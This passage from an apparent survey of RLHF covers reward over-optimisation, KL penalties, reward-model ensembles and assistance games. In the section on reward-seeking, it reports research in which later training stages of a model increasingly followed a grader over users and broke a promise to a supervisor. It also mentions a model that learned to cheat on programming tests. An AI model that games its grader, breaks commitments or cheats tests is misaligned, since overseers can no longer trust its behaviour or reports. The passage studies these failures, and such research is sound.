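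Researchers call the result *over-optimisation*, meaning that the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human labels would have cost too much, they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of human annotators. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the large one.

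The large model's score rose at first and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fitted the curves:

- choosing the best of n answers: d · (α − β · d)
- reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, picking the best of about 150 answers (d = 2) gains 1 point, while picking the best of about 22,000 (d = 3) gains only 0.75. The team chose the first formula using up to 1,000 answers, and it also held when they later tested up to 60,000.

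Larger reward models and more labels helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model did not exploit the reward model's errors more than a smaller one did.

Random noise in the scores cannot fully explain the fall in true quality. If each score were the true quality plus independent bell-curve noise, some answers would score too high, but true quality would still rise with the score on average. The fall suggests that the reward model makes different kinds of errors as the answers become less like those it learned from.

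The problem persists without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these results, and correcting for answer length did not help.

More recent work asks how far a given amount of data lets a developer go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

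√( min{ log M, K } )

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. A budget of K allows a developer to pick the best of roughly e^K answers, and M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers beats the average by an amount that grows with √(log m). Once K exceeds log M, the developer is choosing among answers that the data cannot tell apart.

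The safe distance therefore grows very slowly. Doubling the distance that 1,000 comparisons support would take a million comparisons. The predicted curve closely fitted the peak gains in tests with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. It still fitted fairly well when random errors changed a third of the labels. Aouad and colleagues selected and reweighted existing answers without training a policy, and they have not yet tested the law with human labels.

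*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) models a system that optimises an approximate reward over a very large set of outcomes. In this model, the system performs catastrophically badly with high probability.

### The KL penalty in place of uncertainty

The usual protection is the KL penalty. Ziegler and colleagues credit it to Jaques and colleagues, who worked on generating sequences such as melodies. *Sequence Tutor* (2016) starts from a model trained on existing sequences, treats it as a *prior policy*, and maximises a reward while staying close to it:

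E[ r ] / c − KL( new model ‖ original model )

Multiplying by c gives the RLHF objective. *Sequence Tutor* took the idea from KL control, a branch of control theory. Control theory is also part of robotics, but the idea did not reach RLHF through research on robots that learn what people want.

Ziegler's team used the penalty to keep answers varied and within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. In the style tasks, they also used it to keep the text coherent and on topic, two qualities the annotators were not judging.

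The KL penalty substitutes for uncertainty by keeping the system within the range where its reward estimate is valid. A system that tracked where that estimate was poor could be cautious only there, but the KL penalty does not use that information. If training makes two answers each ten times as likely as before, the penalty is the same for both, even if annotators have judged a thousand answers like the first and none like the second.

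*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) lists a Bayesian interpretation of the penalty among its contributions. Direct preference optimisation starts from a formula for the best policy, in which the initial model's probabilities act as a prior and the rewards as evidence. But the result is still a distribution over answers, not over reward functions.

The 2022 experiments by Gao and colleagues cast doubt on how much the penalty helps. At any given distance from the starting model, the true score was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, which had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend heavily on their settings.

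*Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weights the KL penalty by how certain the starting model is about the next token. This beat the standard penalty on addition problems. The weighting loosens the penalty where the starting model is unsure, to encourage exploration, whereas a robot in Lavaland becomes more careful where it is unsure about the reward. The weighting also does not correct a starting model that is confidently wrong.

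### Ensembles and error bars

Developers can bring uncertainty back more directly by training several reward models and distrusting answers on which they disagree. Suppose five models give one answer an average score of 2.0 with a spread of 0.1, and another an average of 2.5 with a spread of 1.0. If the developer subtracts the spread from the average, the first answer scores higher, at 1.9 against 1.5.

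Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested such ensembles both in reinforcement learning and in choosing among finished answers. Ensembles reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. They worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when the members differed only in fine-tuning, which supports Gleave and Irving's suspicion that copies of one language model are too alike. Even separately pretrained members shared some errors. If all five models overrate long answers by the same amount, the spread of their scores stays small.

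Pretraining several large models takes a lot of computing, so researchers have looked for ways to get variety among models with less. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share most of one network and methods that average the parameters of several reward models. Both save computing, but models that share a network may also share its weaknesses.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of putting error bars on a reward model's scores: two kinds of ensemble, a method that randomly switches off parts of the network, and a Bayesian one. The Bayesian method closely resembles the cup-carrying robot's reward. It computes a weighted sum of features and keeps a bell-curve belief about the weights:

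score = θ · z, uncertainty = √( zᵀ H⁻¹ z )

Here z is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent the prompt and answer. H summarises the comparisons so far, so the uncertainty is large for answers that differ from the training data in ways the comparisons did not cover.

This method did best in most settings, but an ensemble beat it on one of the three training datasets. The choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods that kept the language model fixed did much better when it had already been trained to judge answers. The benefit of larger models tapered off, which *RewardUQ* attributes to overconfidence. The comparison did not include training a policy, so it does not show whether better uncertainty estimates would improve the resulting chatbot.

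### Whose preferences the model follows

In an assistance game, feedback is evidence about the reward, so the robot gains nothing by obtaining good feedback for bad work. A policy trained by reinforcement learning from a grader can gain from this because the grader's score is its reward. Better uncertainty estimates would not help if the policy learned to maximize the score itself.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested which of the two a model follows. The difficulty is that serving the user and pleasing the grader usually call for the same behaviour. The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated them in three steps:

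1. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and measured how far the style shifted toward whatever the grader was supposed to like.

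They applied this to four stages of one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, without its safety training. Later versions followed the grader more, on average, across 14 sets of coding tasks. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, so the models had not simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

A second experiment used honesty instead of style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

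| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the first column, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring honesty, but the late version still mostly broke its promise. The result resembles an assistance game, except that the model adjusts its behaviour to evidence about the grader's preferences instead of those of the person it should be serving.

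This result comes from one training run that used automatic graders rather than reward models fitted to human choices, so it shows that reinforcement learning can produce this tendency, but not how strong the tendency is in a chatbot trained by standard RLHF. Højmark and colleagues also tested a model from other researchers that had learned to cheat on programming tests during training. It shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

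### Assistance games at a larger scale

For years, researchers could solve assistance games only for toy problems, because the robot has to plan for every reward the person might have. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) cut the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. Even so, earlier studies of assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

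*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised the number of possible goals to more than 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft but cannot see the plan. The reward is one point for each correct block and minus one for each wrong block.

Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm used for InstructGPT, failed to train an assistant that could help a player build. Most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates prediction from choosing actions. One part of its network estimates which block belongs in each position, and another predicts the player's next action. A search procedure adapted from the chess and Go program AlphaZero then uses both predictions to plan.

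With simulated players, the researchers compared the assistant with two others trained by imitation, which correspond to the early stages of language-model training:

| Assistant | Blocks the player placed or broke | Share of the house the assistant built |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict players | 240 | 2% |
| Also trained on an expert helper's actions | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

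Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant trained on expert help and 4.0 for a human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the other extra blocks, much as Bajcsy's robot arm used a single push to adjust the rest of its path.

Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare their assistant with full RLHF, partly because judging a single step to the left or right makes little sense. They also needed a good model of human players. Simulated players that only maximised reward built much faster than real people and predicted their behaviour poorly. The best assistants were trained with simulated players that combined planning with imitation of recorded games.

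The team proposes a similar method for language models but has not tried it. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and another language model that knows the task would judge the outcome. This would remove the assistant's incentive to fool the user, though it might still have an incentive to fool the judge. Højmark's results suggest that a model can learn to follow a judge's preferences.

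### Asking before answering

A clarifying question is a chatbot's closest equivalent to the robot that announces its plan and waits. Suppose a user with two subscriptions writes "cancel my subscription", and the chatbot estimates a 60% chance that the user means a particular one. If the right cancellation earns 10 points, the wrong one earns none, and asking subtracts 1 point for trying the user's patience, then guessing earns 6 points on average and asking earns 9.

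Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF discourages such questions because annotators rate one reply at a time. Under Knox's interpretation of scores as advantages, annotators already count a question's benefit to the next reply. If they do, the model can still learn to ask.

Asking the user a question also resolves less uncertainty than it would in an assistance game. The user's reply becomes part of the prompt, so the chatbot can learn which subscription to cancel, but the reply does not update the frozen reward model. If that model overrates confident answers, training will already have favoured them, however clearly users later explain what they want.
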